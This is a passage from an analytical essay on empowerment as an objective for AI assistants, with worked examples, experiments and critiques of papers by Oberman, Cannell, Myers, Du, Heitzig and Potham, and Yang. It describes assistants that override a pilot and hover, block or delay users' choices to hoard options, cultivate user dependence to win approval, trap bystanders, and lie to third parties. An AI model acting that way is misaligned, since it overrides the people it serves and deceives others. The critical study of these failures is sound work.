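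When a person hasn't yet formed a preference, an assistant can treat it as unknown, as Kreps did for future tastes, and average over a reward distribution. This works if the options don't affect which taste the person ends up with. But Scheibehenne and colleagues list raised expectations among the proposed reasons for choice overload, and a menu that raises expectations changes the distribution.

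Suppose easy-going people get 0.9 from either a small or a large menu, while demanding people get 0.4 from the small one and 0.6 from the large one. For either kind of person, the large menu is at least as good. But if the small menu leaves 20% of people demanding and the large one makes 80% of them demanding, average reward falls from 0.80 to 0.66. (This average also requires a common scale for comparing the rewards of people with different tastes, which the guarantee for every reward did not need.)

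A designer can restore the guarantee by deciding in advance which reward to judge outcomes by, such as the one the person had before the assistant arrived. But the assistant then treats even welcome changes in the person's tastes as errors.

### Advice that changes what the person does

The proofs for longer interactions fixed the robot's policy and then treated the person as facing an ordinary decision process alone. An assistant that gives advice is part of the person's surroundings but also affects how they choose. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who follows the advice with probability ε at each step and otherwise does what they intended.

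To limit how much value such influence can remove, Oberman uses a general bound. Take two processes that start in the same state, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the probabilities they give to any event (a set of combinations of action and next state) differ by at most κ. Their total values then differ by at most

κ/(1 − γ)²

To prove the bound, we replace the first process with the second, one step at a time. Replacing step t redirects at most κ of the probability. The redirected part can lose at most all the value from that step on, which is 1/(1 − γ), and discounting multiplies this by γᵗ. Adding κγᵗ/(1 − γ) over all steps gives the bound. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which probability can be redirected, and the other from how much value can be lost each time.

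In Oberman's example, where γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.05, the bound on the loss is correct but larger than any loss that can occur. The bound is 0.05/0.01 = 5, half the highest possible value of 10, so Oberman concludes that redirecting 5% of the probability at each step can halve the total value. The proof overestimates the loss because it counts the full loss for every mishap, even when the person has already lost everything.

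A tighter limit follows from pairing the two processes so that they still agree after t + 1 steps with probability at least (1 − κ)^(t+1). Rewards can differ only once the processes have parted, so the gap is at most

Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − κ)^(t+1)] = κ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − κ)))

For the same numbers, this limit is 3.4 out of 10. A process with a 5% chance at each step of losing that step's reward and all later ones reaches it exactly. In a two-state example of Oberman's, where bad advice affects only the next state and not the current reward, the loss is 3.1. So at γ = 0.9, a 5% disturbance reduces the value by at most about a third. At γ = 0.99 the limit rises to 84% of the value, which supports Oberman's main point that a small influence at each step can do great harm over a long horizon.

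The probability ε may also grow. In Oberman's model, each message that encourages dependence moves ε closer to 1, and ε may fall when the encouragement stops. The advisor earns approval from the user, and more reliant users give more approval for the same answer. Encouraging dependence makes the current answer slightly less useful, so it benefits the advisor only if the relationship lasts long enough. For one set of parameters, the advisor's best strategy is never to encourage dependence in sessions of 15 rounds, but to encourage it in sessions of 16. Oberman calls the equation for ε a caricature, and the exact threshold depends on that equation. The model also leaves out people who use the advice to form a better plan of their own, which is much of the reason for asking an expert.

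Only some measures of empowerment detect this kind of influence. Suppose half the users of the two-lamp panel want red and half want green. Each user follows the advisor half the time and otherwise presses the button for the lamp they want. The advisor recommends a button by tossing a coin. Capacity is still one bit, because the buttons work. Effective empowerment across users is also one bit, because their presses still determine which lamp lights, and the measure doesn't depend on whether the person or the advisor decided on the press. But only 75% of users get the lamp they want, and goal revelation has fallen from 1 bit to 0.19.

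Goal-attainment capability falls from 1 to 0.75 for each lamp, so a robot that uses individual power would detect the loss if its model of the person included its own effect on them. The robot would then have to predict how people respond to advice, as well as how they choose when left alone.

### Control as something worth having in itself

Influence need not lower reward. Oberman considers a benevolent advisor that always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person gets the full reward of 1 in every round, but they can guarantee themselves only 1 − ε whatever the advisor recommends, so they could not prevent the loss if the advisor turned against them. Oberman connects this to Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used.

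This suggests a different defence of empowerment, which is that control may be worth having for its own sake. An assistant would then do something good by increasing it, even when the person's outcomes stay the same. The best-known version of this view is Amartya Sen's capability approach, in which how well off people are depends partly on the lives they could choose, not only on the life they lead. In Sen's standard example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could eat.

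People's behaviour gives this view some support, though the evidence is ambiguous. *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon* (Savage, 2024) describes a classic 2003 study, which reported that people prefer to keep the option to choose even when the choice doesn't help them. They might do this because they value choosing or because they mistakenly expect to benefit.

Control could be valuable in itself without raising reward, if reward means how good the outcomes are for the person. A designer could define reward more broadly by adding λ for each bit of capacity. Raising empowerment then raises the capacity term by definition, but the reward from outcomes can still fall. For the person with β = 2 whose panel grew from two buttons to eleven, capacity rose by 2.46 bits and the expected reward from outcomes fell by 0.46, so the change is an improvement only if λ is above about 0.19 per bit.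 How much a person values control is another preference the assistant doesn't know.

It is also doubtful that people value channel capacity itself. With the rooms blocked, the board of seven switches still allowed 512 different sequences of events over three steps, or nine bits, but its owner couldn't enter any of the four rooms. Sen's approach concerns ways of living that people have reason to value, so a measure of goal attainment fits it better than a count of distinguishable outcomes. In *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin denies that more choice is always better, even for people who value autonomy. He places the intrinsic value in being recognised as someone capable of choosing, and having more options doesn't add to that recognition. On his view, an assistant can respect a person's control by asking before it locks the savings account, even if the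 lock leaves the person with fewer options.

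## Time horizons: keeping options and using them

A client who locks a savings account gives up options on purpose, and most other choices use up options too. Kreps's diner is better off with both fish and steak on the menu than with only one of them, because they don't yet know which they will want. Once they have ordered the fish, losing the steak does them no harm, because the reward comes from the option a person takes. An assistant that maximises options therefore has a reason to stop the person from choosing, even though choosing is how they get the reward. As before, calculations without a named source are illustrative.

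Suppose a person holds four options and gets a reward of 1 by taking one, after which none remain. Capacity is 2 bits at every step up to and including the choice, and zero afterwards. An assistant adds up capacity over time with γ = 0.9:

| When the person chooses | Person's discounted reward | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 2 |
| After 5 steps | 0.59 | 9.4 |
| After 20 steps | 0.12 | 17.8 |
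| Never | 0 | 20 |

Each step of delay lowers the person's reward by a tenth but raises the assistant's score, so the assistant gets its highest score by preventing the choice forever.

The score goes wrong because it counts the same choice at every step. A person who holds four options for ten steps still has only one choice to make. A better measure of control doesn't help if the assistant still adds it up at every step. For example, average optimal value is 1 before the choice, since the person can collect a reward of 1. Its total over the ten steps is 10 if they never collect the reward and 1 if they collect it now.

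The score of 20 also assumes that the options stay real while the assistant protects them. If the assistant blocks every attempt to choose, the person has no options at all. Suppose the person presses one of four buttons at every step and the assistant lets each press work with probability q. Ignoring the option to wait, capacity is then 2q bits per step, and the total is

2q / (1 − 0.9(1 − q))

This is 2 for q = 1, 1.8 for q = ½ and 0 for q = 0, so an assistant that takes its own interference into account does best by letting the person choose. But it still has a reason to talk the person into waiting. If the person waits, the buttons keep working but nobody presses them, and the score is 20 again.

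### A landing, a tunnel and a child

Researchers who developed these methods have reported such conflicts. Du and colleagues asked people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. The copilot earned a reward for landing successfully at the right site, which it could not see, and a bonus for empowerment. To estimate empowerment, the software simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how widely their end points varied. In tests with simulated pilots, they tried weights on this bonus from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which could prevent landing.

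The four options show why the weight matters so much. Suppose the assistant maximises the person's reward plus c times the score. If the person chooses after n steps, the total for γ = 0.9 is

20c + 0.9ⁿ × (1 − 18c)

Choosing immediately is best when c is below 1/18, and never choosing is best when c is above it. With γ = 0.99, the threshold drops to 1/198, so an assistant with a longer horizon needs a smaller weight. The threshold also rises in proportion to the reward from choosing, so a designer needs some idea of how much the person gains in order to set the weight, even though the assistant was supposed to work without that information.

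In their reply to the paper's reviewers, the same researchers gave the example of a goal inside a tunnel. Suppose a person on a grid can try to move in four directions and stays in place if a wall blocks the move. Their one-step empowerment is 2 bits in the open, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in a narrow tunnel and 1 bit at its closed end. A person who starts in the open therefore has to give up half of their one-step empowerment to reach a goal at the closed end.

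*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and loses many possible holidays. The paper uses effective empowerment, which handles a single choice better than capacity does. A person who always waits has zero effective empowerment, whereas someone who picks one of four permanent outcomes at random has 2 bits, so an assistant that maximises effective empowerment would let them choose.

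The conflict returns when one choice removes a series of later ones. Suppose a family picks among eight holiday destinations at random each year, and the state of the world includes a record of every trip. Each year's choice then adds 3 bits, for a discounted total of 30 at γ = 0.9. If having a child leaves only two feasible destinations, each year adds 1 bit and the total is 10. The decision about the child can add at most one more bit. An assistant that counts only these choices therefore scores higher if the family stays childless, however much the parents want a child. A fuller description would include the new choices that a child brings, but people's reasons for having children have little to do with whether those choices add more bits than the lost holiday options would have.

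### When every loss is temporary

These cases differ in whether the person can go back. Someone in a tunnel can walk out again, and a measure with a long enough horizon accounts for this. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) describes experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant helps a "leader" on a grid without knowing the leader's reward. An assistant with a short planning horizon blocks the entrance to a tunnel to keep the leader from moving somewhere with fewer options, but one with a long enough horizon moves aside, and the leader reaches a large reward at the far end.

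A simple count suggests why. Suppose an open room has 16 squares and a tunnel adds four more. Given enough time, a person can get from any square to any other, so their empowerment is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits both in the room and at the end of the tunnel. Entering the tunnel therefore does not change their empowerment, but blocking it leaves only 16 squares and lowers empowerment to 4 bits.

Ergodicity extends this feature of the tunnel to the whole world. If every state stays reachable, no choice uses anything up for good. Suppose the four options come back ten steps after the person takes one. At γ = 0.9, a single choice costs the assistant 11.7 of its 20 bits. At γ = 0.999, it costs about 20 bits out of 2,000, or 1%. If the options never come back, the loss is 18 out of 20 bits at γ = 0.9 and 1,998 out of 2,000 at γ = 0.999. The theorem of Myers and colleagues concerns γ close to 1, where temporary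 losses from a single choice hardly matter and permanent ones take nearly everything. By assuming ergodicity, it leaves out the permanent ones. (Frequent choices remain expensive even in an ergodic world. Someone who uses the four options every time they return has them on only one step in eleven.)

The resetting worlds that satisfy the assumption resemble many simulations, where a new round begins with the blocks back on the grid. They don't resemble human life, in which parents can't return to a world where their child was never born and a person who has revealed a secret can't make everyone forget it.

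The last example requires recording history in the state, which Myers and colleagues suggest in their appendix. But a state that contains the full history can never occur twice, because the history keeps growing. This also breaks the stronger condition that the proof needs, that every state stays reachable.

Ageing removes options whether or not anyone uses them. Suppose the four options expire after five steps. The assistant's score is 8.2 whether the person chooses on the last possible step or lets the options lapse, so the deadline gives the assistant no reason to ensure that the person chooses in time. The person gets a reward of 0.66 in the first case and nothing in the second.

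Cannell notes that a person about to die has an empowerment close to zero, so an assistant that maximises empowerment has a strong reason to prolong life. Most people want this most of the time, but it conflicts with the wishes of a patient who refuses a treatment that would add a few months, because the assistant's score includes those months whatever they are like for the patient.

### Whose horizon the assistant uses

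A designer picks the assistant's discount factor, which can differ from the person's. Suppose an assistant can leave a person with four options at every step, or take them all away for ten steps and provide sixteen from then on. To keep this separate from the earlier problem, assume options remain available after they're used.

Four options are worth 2 bits per step and sixteen are worth 4, so the assistant prefers to wait if 4γ¹⁰ is greater than 2, which holds for γ above 0.933. The person's expected reward grows much more slowly with the number of options. If each option has an independent reward between 0 and 1, the best of four averages 0.80 and the best of sixteen averages 0.94. The person gains from waiting only if their own γ is above 0.984. An assistant with γ = 0.99 would therefore make a person with γ = 0.9 wait, which cuts the person's expected discounted reward from 8.0 to 3.3.

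Giving the assistant and the person the same discount factor does not solve the problem. At γ = 0.95, waiting raises the assistant's total from 40 to 48 bits but lowers the person's expected reward from 16 to 11. The assistant accepts the delay because it doubles the number of bits per step, but the person's reward per step rises by less than a fifth.

Some people have no single discount factor for an assistant to copy. Suppose someone counts any future reward at half its size, however long the delay, and can have 1 on day 10 or 1.5 on day 11. On day 0 they prefer to wait, because they compare 0.5 with 0.75. On day 10 they compare 1 with 0.75 and take the smaller reward. A constant γ ranks the two rewards the same way on both days, so it can't reproduce the switch. An assistant follows the person's earlier preference if it locks the reward away until day 11 and their later one if it leaves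 the reward available on day 10, and the person's options alone give no reason to favor either preference.

The measure can also cover too few steps. Du and colleagues leave the number of steps to the designer. Over five steps, the measure counts the ten-step wait only as a loss, even for a person who would gladly wait for sixteen options.

Myers and colleagues compared their standard assistant, which planned ahead with γ = 0.9, with a greedy one that used γ = 0 and took the most empowering action at each step. The greedy assistant did far worse. One likely reason is that clearing a path can take several moves, and the first may bring no gain. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant should plan ahead, but it included no γ above 0.9, so it doesn't show whether a longer horizon would help or would make an assistant hold on to options for too long.

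### The argument that long horizons converge

A defender of empowerment can reply that these conflicts come from looking at rewards that arrive too soon. People with very different long-term goals need much the same things in the meantime, such as health, money, knowledge and influence. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* quotes a leading statement of it by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that attaining certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.

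Cannell builds a proposal for safe AI on this idea. He argues that an AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values because it "simply needs to empower us", and he uses evolution as support. People reproduce about 32 years after birth, or 10¹¹ cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms, which is much too far ahead for a brain to plan explicitly. People instead evolved drives with earlier rewards, such as curiosity and the pursuit of status, and he interprets most of these as forms of empowerment. In his view, empowerment is a safe target because the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge on one path as the planning horizon grows.

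In the discussion below the essay, he puts the claim as a limit. There is some function P that measures a person's power in each state, and as γ approaches 1,

the plan that maximises Σ γᵗP(sₜ) ≈ the plan that maximises Σ γᵗR(sₜ)

for a wide class of rewards R. He refers to convergence theorems but doesn't derive this limit from them. The theorems of Turner and colleagues support a weaker claim, that states with more options are the better choice under most relabellings of a reward distribution. Bostrom's statement is also weaker. Money can raise the chances of reaching most goals even though few goals call for saving as much as possible forever.

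If P is capacity, a variant of the four-option example contradicts the limit. Suppose the option a person takes brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, as a good home or a good marriage might. Choosing now is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The plan that maximises total capacity is still to keep all four options forever, which gives the person no reward. A longer horizon therefore increases the person's loss from never choosing.

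Commenters on the essay raised the same problem. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI of this kind would want him to accumulate resources but not spend them. He compared people's values to rivers that run into one ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from. Another commenter gave examples of people who deliberately give up options, such as tourists on a deep-sea submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. That commenter also cited the hovering copilot as evidence.

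Cannell replied that the landing game is too short. If the craft had limited fuel, a crash killed the pilot, and a safe landing led to years of further life, then landing would be the empowering plan. Those changes would make the assistant land, but not necessarily at once. Suppose hovering gives 2 bits per step for ten steps, until the fuel runs out, and life on the ground gives 1 bit per step. At γ = 0.9, landing at once scores 10, hovering until the crash scores 13.0, and hovering for ten steps before landing scores 16.5, so the assistant waits until the tank is empty to land. It lands at once only if life on the ground offers more bits per step than hovering.

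He also argued that people who seem to spend options are mostly exchanging them for others. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and a submarine trip leaves the tourist with knowledge and a good story. A comment on *Questions about value lock-in, paternalism, and empowerment* makes the same argument. This argument weakens the objection in cases where the person gets at least as many options back. But whether a friendship adds as many bits of empowerment as spending the money removed depends on how finely the designer describes friendships and purchases. Cannell acknowledges that some spending is not an exchange, such as buying an expensive meal to eat alone at home.

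For such cases, he would combine empowerment with a learned model of what people want in the short term, which is why the title of his essay includes "almost". He expects short-term wishes to be easier to learn than long-term ones. This is plausible for meals, where a person's choices give quick feedback. But the short-term model doesn't cover the parents or the homeowner, because the reward from a child or a home lasts for decades, and he would leave long-term rewards to empowerment.

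In another objection, a commenter imagined one AI that spends Monday gathering resources and hands them to the person on Tuesday, and a second that spends Monday brainwashing the person to want more power. The person gains options from Tuesday onwards in both cases, so the commenter didn't see how the formula would favour the first AI. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than a human could produce wealth faster than it could by altering the person. This makes brainwashing less likely only because it is inefficient. If changing someone's wishes were the most efficient way to stop them from spending, the formula would favour it.

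A commenter also asked what such an AI would do if a person decided to end their life after five hundred years. Cannell replied that an AI that aimed only to empower that person would never want them to give up, and argued that any fully successful form of alignment would prevent suicide. He reasoned that a person's earlier self would usually have wanted to live, and that nearly everyone would prefer relief from suffering to death if relief were possible. These reasons are strongest when the wish to die comes from treatable suffering, and carry less weight when a person has made a settled decision after a long life, as in the commenter's example.

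*Reaction to empowerment is almost all we need* (2023) discusses a related worry, that an AI would erase the practical differences between a person and the most long-term-minded version of that person. For example, someone who wanted to live alone in the mountains might not be allowed to. In the discussion of that post, a defender who appears to be Cannell conceded that empowerment matches a person's goals perfectly only in the limit where γ reaches 1. Few people have goals close to that limit, where, according to the defender, all agents follow the same plan of taking control of the universe.

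### When the argument succeeds

The convergence argument does work for part of a life. Suppose that nothing the assistant does before step T changes the person's reward before then, and that from step T onwards the person chooses freely from an attainable set K. Apart from a constant, the person's value is

γᵀ × V_K(R)

Help before step T then matters only through its effect on K, so the earlier conditions on adding and removing outcomes apply for any discount factor the person has.

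A long horizon can therefore make these conditions easier to meet, but it doesn't replace them. Money a student saves before graduation adds to what they can do afterwards and rules out few options. Years of training for one profession make some careers possible and rule out others, so the student's goals matter even though the rewards are distant.

If preparation does reduce earlier rewards, the later gain has to make up for it. Let L be the discounted reward that the person gives up before step T, and let K′ be the enlarged set. The person benefits if

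γᵀ × [V_K′(R) − V_K(R)] > L

Reward has to come late enough in the sense that the early steps must carry little of the total weight. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of it, so going ten steps without reward is a large sacrifice. At γ = 0.99, they carry only 10%.

From step T onwards, the assistant must also let the person spend the options. Scoring it on a running total of empowerment gives it a reason to prevent that. A designer could instead score empowerment once, at step T, so that later choices don't affect the score. But a fixed date suits few people. The student may need ten more years, and a pensioner may want to spend the money today. A commenter on the essay noted that a cut-off that is too early makes the assistant short-sighted, and one that is too late makes it hoard options.

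The person could announce the date themselves. An assistant whose score keeps growing until the announcement then has a reason to delay it, for example by recommending one more year of saving. To remove that reason, the score must not depend on when the person decides. The same commenter suggested a separate module that recognises when someone intends to commit to a goal and switches the assistant from preserving options to helping with that goal, but doubted that this would work well. Such a module has to infer something about the person's intentions. During the years of preparation, it only has to recognise that the person has made a choice, but once it switches, the assistant also needs to know what they chose.

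## When other people are affected or respond

The guarantees so far concern one person and one assistant, and treat everyone else as part of a fixed environment. But other people react to the person's options, and the assistant's help can take options away from those other people. As before, calculations without a named source are illustrative.

### An option that makes its owner worse off

A baker supplies a café. The baker uses either good or cheap flour, and the café places either a large or a small order. The café can't tell which flour is in the bread until after it has ordered, but it knows which kinds the baker can get. The baker's reward comes first in each cell and the café's second:

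| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Good flour | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Cheap flour | 6, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the baker can get only good flour, the café does best with a large order, and the baker gets 5. Then an assistant finds a supplier of cheap flour. Cheap flour earns the baker 1 more whatever the café orders, so a baker who chooses perfectly will use it. The café expects this, so it places a small order, and the baker gets 2.

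The baker would do better to give up the new supplier. The economist Thomas Schelling is known for analysing such commitments, which work by changing what other people do. The locked savings account, by contrast, was a commitment against the client's own temptation. The café has to know about the baker's commitment, because if the baker gives up the supplier in secret, the café still places a small order and the baker gets only 1.

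Capacity rises from zero to one bit when the cheap flour arrives, whether or not the robot foresees the smaller order. A robot that expects the café to keep placing large orders also predicts that the baker's reward will rise from 5 to 6.

The theorem about attainable sets is still true, but the robot has applied it to the wrong sets. At first the baker can attain one outcome, good flour with a large order. After the café responds, the baker can attain a small order with either flour, but no longer the original outcome. A robot that compared the two sets after everyone had responded would see that the change fails the inclusion test. But to predict the response, it has to know something about what the café wants. Empowerment was supposed to let the robot avoid inferring the baker's reward, but the robot now has to infer the rewards of the people the baker deals with.

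Choosing better can also lower a person's expected reward when someone else responds to how they choose. On a fixed menu, a higher rationality coefficient β never lowers a Boltzmann-rational person's expected reward. But the café decides what to order based on the flour it expects, and it gains from a large order only if it expects good flour more than a third of the time. A Boltzmann-rational baker uses good flour with probability 1/(1 + e^β), which is above a third when β is below 0.69. If the café knows how the baker chooses, it therefore gains from a large order at β = 0.6 but not at β = 0.8, and the baker's expected reward falls from 5.65 to 1.69.

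A robot that served only the baker could also lie to the café about the flour. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a related risk for their own robot, which is meant to serve everyone. In coordination games and dilemmas, it might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour if true beliefs would make them less able to attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others and the robot's own model of those others.

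Other people's responses can also bring someone more reward than their empowerment would suggest. A bedridden man whose wife knows his wishes may get everything he wants although he can do nothing himself. With sixteen equally likely, mutually exclusive goals, the ceiling that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved would limit someone with zero empowerment to a 6% success rate. But that ceiling holds only if a person's goals affect events solely through their own actions, and his also do so through his wife.

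### Bystanders

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how an assistant affects a bystander who shares a space with its user. The simulated user and bystander walk around a grid with walls and boxes. Each earns a reward of 1 for reaching their goal square, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. The assistant can move boxes but doesn't know either person's goals. Neither person gains anything from the other's failure.

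They first trained the two people alongside an assistant that acted at random, then held the people's behaviour fixed and trained the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment. They define the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's discounted total of effective empowerment is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

The first version of the paper uses hand-designed layouts with a narrow hallway and a user who starts out trapped in a corner. In one layout, the assistant pushed a box that shut the bystander in the hallway and never pulled it back, though it could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of 110 variations of one layout with different key and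 goal positions.

These layouts were built to show the problem, so 106 out of 110 is weak evidence of how common it is. The latest version generates layouts with a program. With an assistant trained on the user's empowerment, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of them, depending on the condition. With an assistant that inferred the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%, so switching to goal inference would not protect bystanders. Neither range is an estimate for real homes or offices, because the user can start out trapped in the generated layouts, as in the earlier ones.

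The percentages also measure only empowerment. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the bystander's reward fell, and a bystander can lose influence over squares they would never have visited.

They also state a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. It concerns "tradeoff" actions, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Under the theorem, the bystander is worse off overall if the trained assistant takes these actions often enough that the bystander's losses from them outweigh any gains from the assistant's other actions.

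As stated, the theorem counts lasting losses more than once. Suppose a bystander is locked in a room. The reference assistant never opens the door but otherwise stays out of the way. The trained assistant opens the door on the first step, then keeps getting in the bystander's way to help the user, leaving the bystander with half a bit per step instead of one. At γ = 0.9, the bystander's total is 4.5 bits with the trained assistant and zero with the reference assistant.

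At every step after the door opens, the theorem compares the bystander's whole future under the two assistants, 5 bits with the trained assistant and 10 with the reference assistant. These steps have a discounted weight of 9, so the losses add up to 45 bits. Opening the door gains 4.5 bits, so the theorem wrongly implies that the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. The sum is correct if each comparison changes a single action and the reference assistant takes over afterwards. Each step the trained assistant spends in the bystander's way then loses half a bit, for a total of 4.5, and opening the door gains 9. The experiments measure empowerment directly, so this error doesn't affect them.

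The first version also tested a remedy: training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across the 106 layouts, this raised the bystander's empowerment in about half and left it close to its level with a random assistant in the rest. The bystander got more reward than with the assistant that served only the user, and the user got less. In the one layout described in detail, both people still got more reward than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues question whether this objective suits an assistant whose job is to help one user, and note that the assistant would have to know what actions each bystander can take.

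Because the bystander's behaviour is fixed, the experiments measure side effects but not responses like the café's.

### When the person cares about the bystander

Taking options from a bystander can lower the user's own reward. Suppose Anna and her brother can each choose from four films. An assistant redirects the household's bandwidth so that Anna can choose from sixteen films and her brother has only one. If each film's reward for each person is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, Anna's average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.94, and her brother's falls from 0.80 to 0.50.

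Suppose Anna's reward is the value of her own evening plus α times the value of his. She gains 0.14 and loses 0.30α, so the change makes her worse off if α is above about 0.47, even though her capacity has doubled from two bits to four.

This is consistent with the guarantee for every reward. That guarantee allows Anna's reward to depend on anything recorded in the state, including her brother's evening. Before the change, she could attain outcomes in which he picked from four films, and now she can't. If she could give the bandwidth back, the old outcomes would remain attainable and she would lose nothing. An assistant that records only what happens on Anna's screen can't detect the loss.

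The sum of the siblings' capacities doesn't show it either. She gains two bits and her brother loses two, so the total stays at four bits.

### Combining the power of several people

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that gives less weight to those who already have a lot. If I_h is the individual power of person h, in bits, their aggregate is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I_h)

where the sum runs over all people and ξ, which is positive, sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. With ξ = 1, P for Anna and her brother falls from 1 to −0.09 when the assistant redirects the bandwidth, so a robot that maximised P would leave the bandwidth alone.

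They derive the formula from axioms. Some are routine, for example that P depends only on how much power people have and not on who has it, and that it rises whenever anyone's power does. The following conditions determine its shape:

- If a person has the same power in two states, they don't affect which state ranks higher.
- Adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged.
- Delaying everyone's goals equally leaves all rankings the same.
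- Inequality aversion: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as the first doesn't end up with less than the second.
- Limited trade-off: some losses of power are so bad that no gain for one other, equally powerful person can make up for them.

The first condition means P must rank states by a sum with one term for each person. An equal delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, so such a shift must not change the ranking. Only three kinds of term satisfy this: a straight line, an exponential that grows without limit, and an exponential that levels off. Inequality aversion requires each extra bit to count for less than the one before, and limited trade-off requires the term to have an upper limit. Only the exponential that levels off meets either condition. The logarithm in front comes from the same additivity axiom as in individual power,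 applied to a single person.

Heitzig and Potham assume either inequality aversion or limited trade-off to reach this result, but they need neither. If the terms could grow without limit, a person with unlimited power would outweigh everyone else in the sum, which the second condition rules out. A designer who accepts that such a person adds nothing has therefore accepted inequality aversion.

The main guarantee concerns a person's last bit of choice. Suppose k + 1 people have one bit each, and a robot could take away one person's bit to give the other k more power. Before the change, the sum in the formula is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards it is more than 1, because the person with zero bits contributes exactly 1 and the others add a positive amount. So if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, the change raises the sum and so lowers P, no matter how much the others gain.

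At ξ = 1, this protects a person against gains for one other person but not for two. The robot would take away someone's only choice, cutting them from two options to one, if that raised two others from two options to more than four each. Protecting each person against gains for everyone else in a world of eight billion people requires a ξ of about 33. But P then gives almost all the weight to the least powerful. Giving a tenth of a bit to one person with zero bits would justify cutting 7.7 billion people from four options to two. Heitzig and Potham admit that this much inequality aversion may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

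Heitzig and Potham (2025) expect the robot to split resources equally between two people if each unit of resources adds the same number of bits of power. It may not split them equally if small amounts are useless. For example, if there are ten doses of a medicine and a patient needs six to benefit, an equal split helps neither of two patients, so the robot would give one of them at least six. Heitzig and Potham list redistribution of power between people among the likely effects of their objective. They leave open whether this is undesirable, since the robot redistributes power only when doing so raises the aggregate.

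### From shared power to reward

P does set a floor under everyone's power. The sum in the formula is at least as large as any one of its terms, so each person's individual power is at least P/ξ. Individual power in turn sets a floor under success, so with N equally likely goals, everyone's average success rate is at least

2^(P/ξ) / N

Suppose each of two people has ten possible goals and can attain two of them with certainty. The floor is 10% at ξ = 1 and 18.7% at ξ = 10, the latter close to the actual 20%. Like the other floors, this one depends on the prior over goals and on the robot's model of how people behave.

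Raising P can still lower the average reward. With ξ = 1, P is higher when both people can attain two of ten goals than when one can attain eight and the other only one, although the average success rate is 20% in the first case and 45% in the second. Someone who cares most about the worse-off person may prefer the first case, but that is a judgement about fairness and doesn't follow from any link between power and reward.

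Redistribution can also raise P without helping anyone. If one person can attain four goals and another two, moving one goal from the first to the second raises P at ξ = 1 from 0.42 to 0.58. But if that goal is the only one the first person wants, and the second has no use for it, the move only harms the first person.

P can even rise while everyone's reward falls. This happens with the baker and the café if the robot counts each of the four combinations of flour and order as a possible goal and correctly predicts what both sides will do. When cheap flour becomes available, the baker's power rises from zero to one bit and the café's stays at one bit, so P at ξ = 1 rises from −0.58 to 0. But the baker's reward falls from 5 to 2 and the café's from 5 to 1. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate how people affect each other's power, and that doing so would take both game theory and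 evidence about how people behave.

Someone also has to decide which people the formula counts. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties here like those in population ethics. For example, if two parents deciding whether to have a child have three bits each, P at ξ = 1 is 2. Adding a newborn with zero bits lowers P to −0.32, so a robot that starts counting the child at birth has a reason to prevent the birth. If the robot already counts the unborn child at zero bits, P is −0.32 both before and after the birth, and rises as the child grows up.

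## What experiments show about the link

Researchers have built assistants meant to raise a person's empowerment and measured whether the person then did better at a task. In most of these experiments, a computer program stood in for the person. Calculations without a named source use the published figures or are illustrative.

### Trapped walkers and a spacecraft

In Du and colleagues' grid experiments, blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner or at the centre. The person always tried to step towards a randomly placed goal. The assistant simulated 1,000 random futures and counted the distinct end states. This count approximates capacity in a deterministic world.

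With the empowerment assistant, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials of each layout. With an assistant that inferred the goal and treated every square as a candidate, the person succeeded in 90% of trials from the corner and 50% from the centre. When the candidates were just two squares, including the right one, the person also succeeded every time with the inference assistant, and did so faster, averaging 2.6 steps from the centre compared with 4.8 with the empowerment assistant.

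These trials nearly meet the premises of the guarantee on average, because the goals were random squares, the person pursued them consistently, and someone boxed in on all sides needs an opening to get anywhere.

The spacecraft copilot used the variance of the end points of random flights as a stand-in for capacity. Du and colleagues note that this assumes noise is small and the same everywhere. Suppose a pilot's commands contribute 4 to the variance and the wind contributes 1 in calm air, while in a storm the commands contribute 1 and the wind 9. The variance doubles from 5 to 10, but if both contributions are normally distributed, the information the commands carry about the end point falls from 1.16 bits to 0.08. The variance also measured what the shared controls could do, rather than what the pilot could do, because the pilot and copilot steered the same craft.

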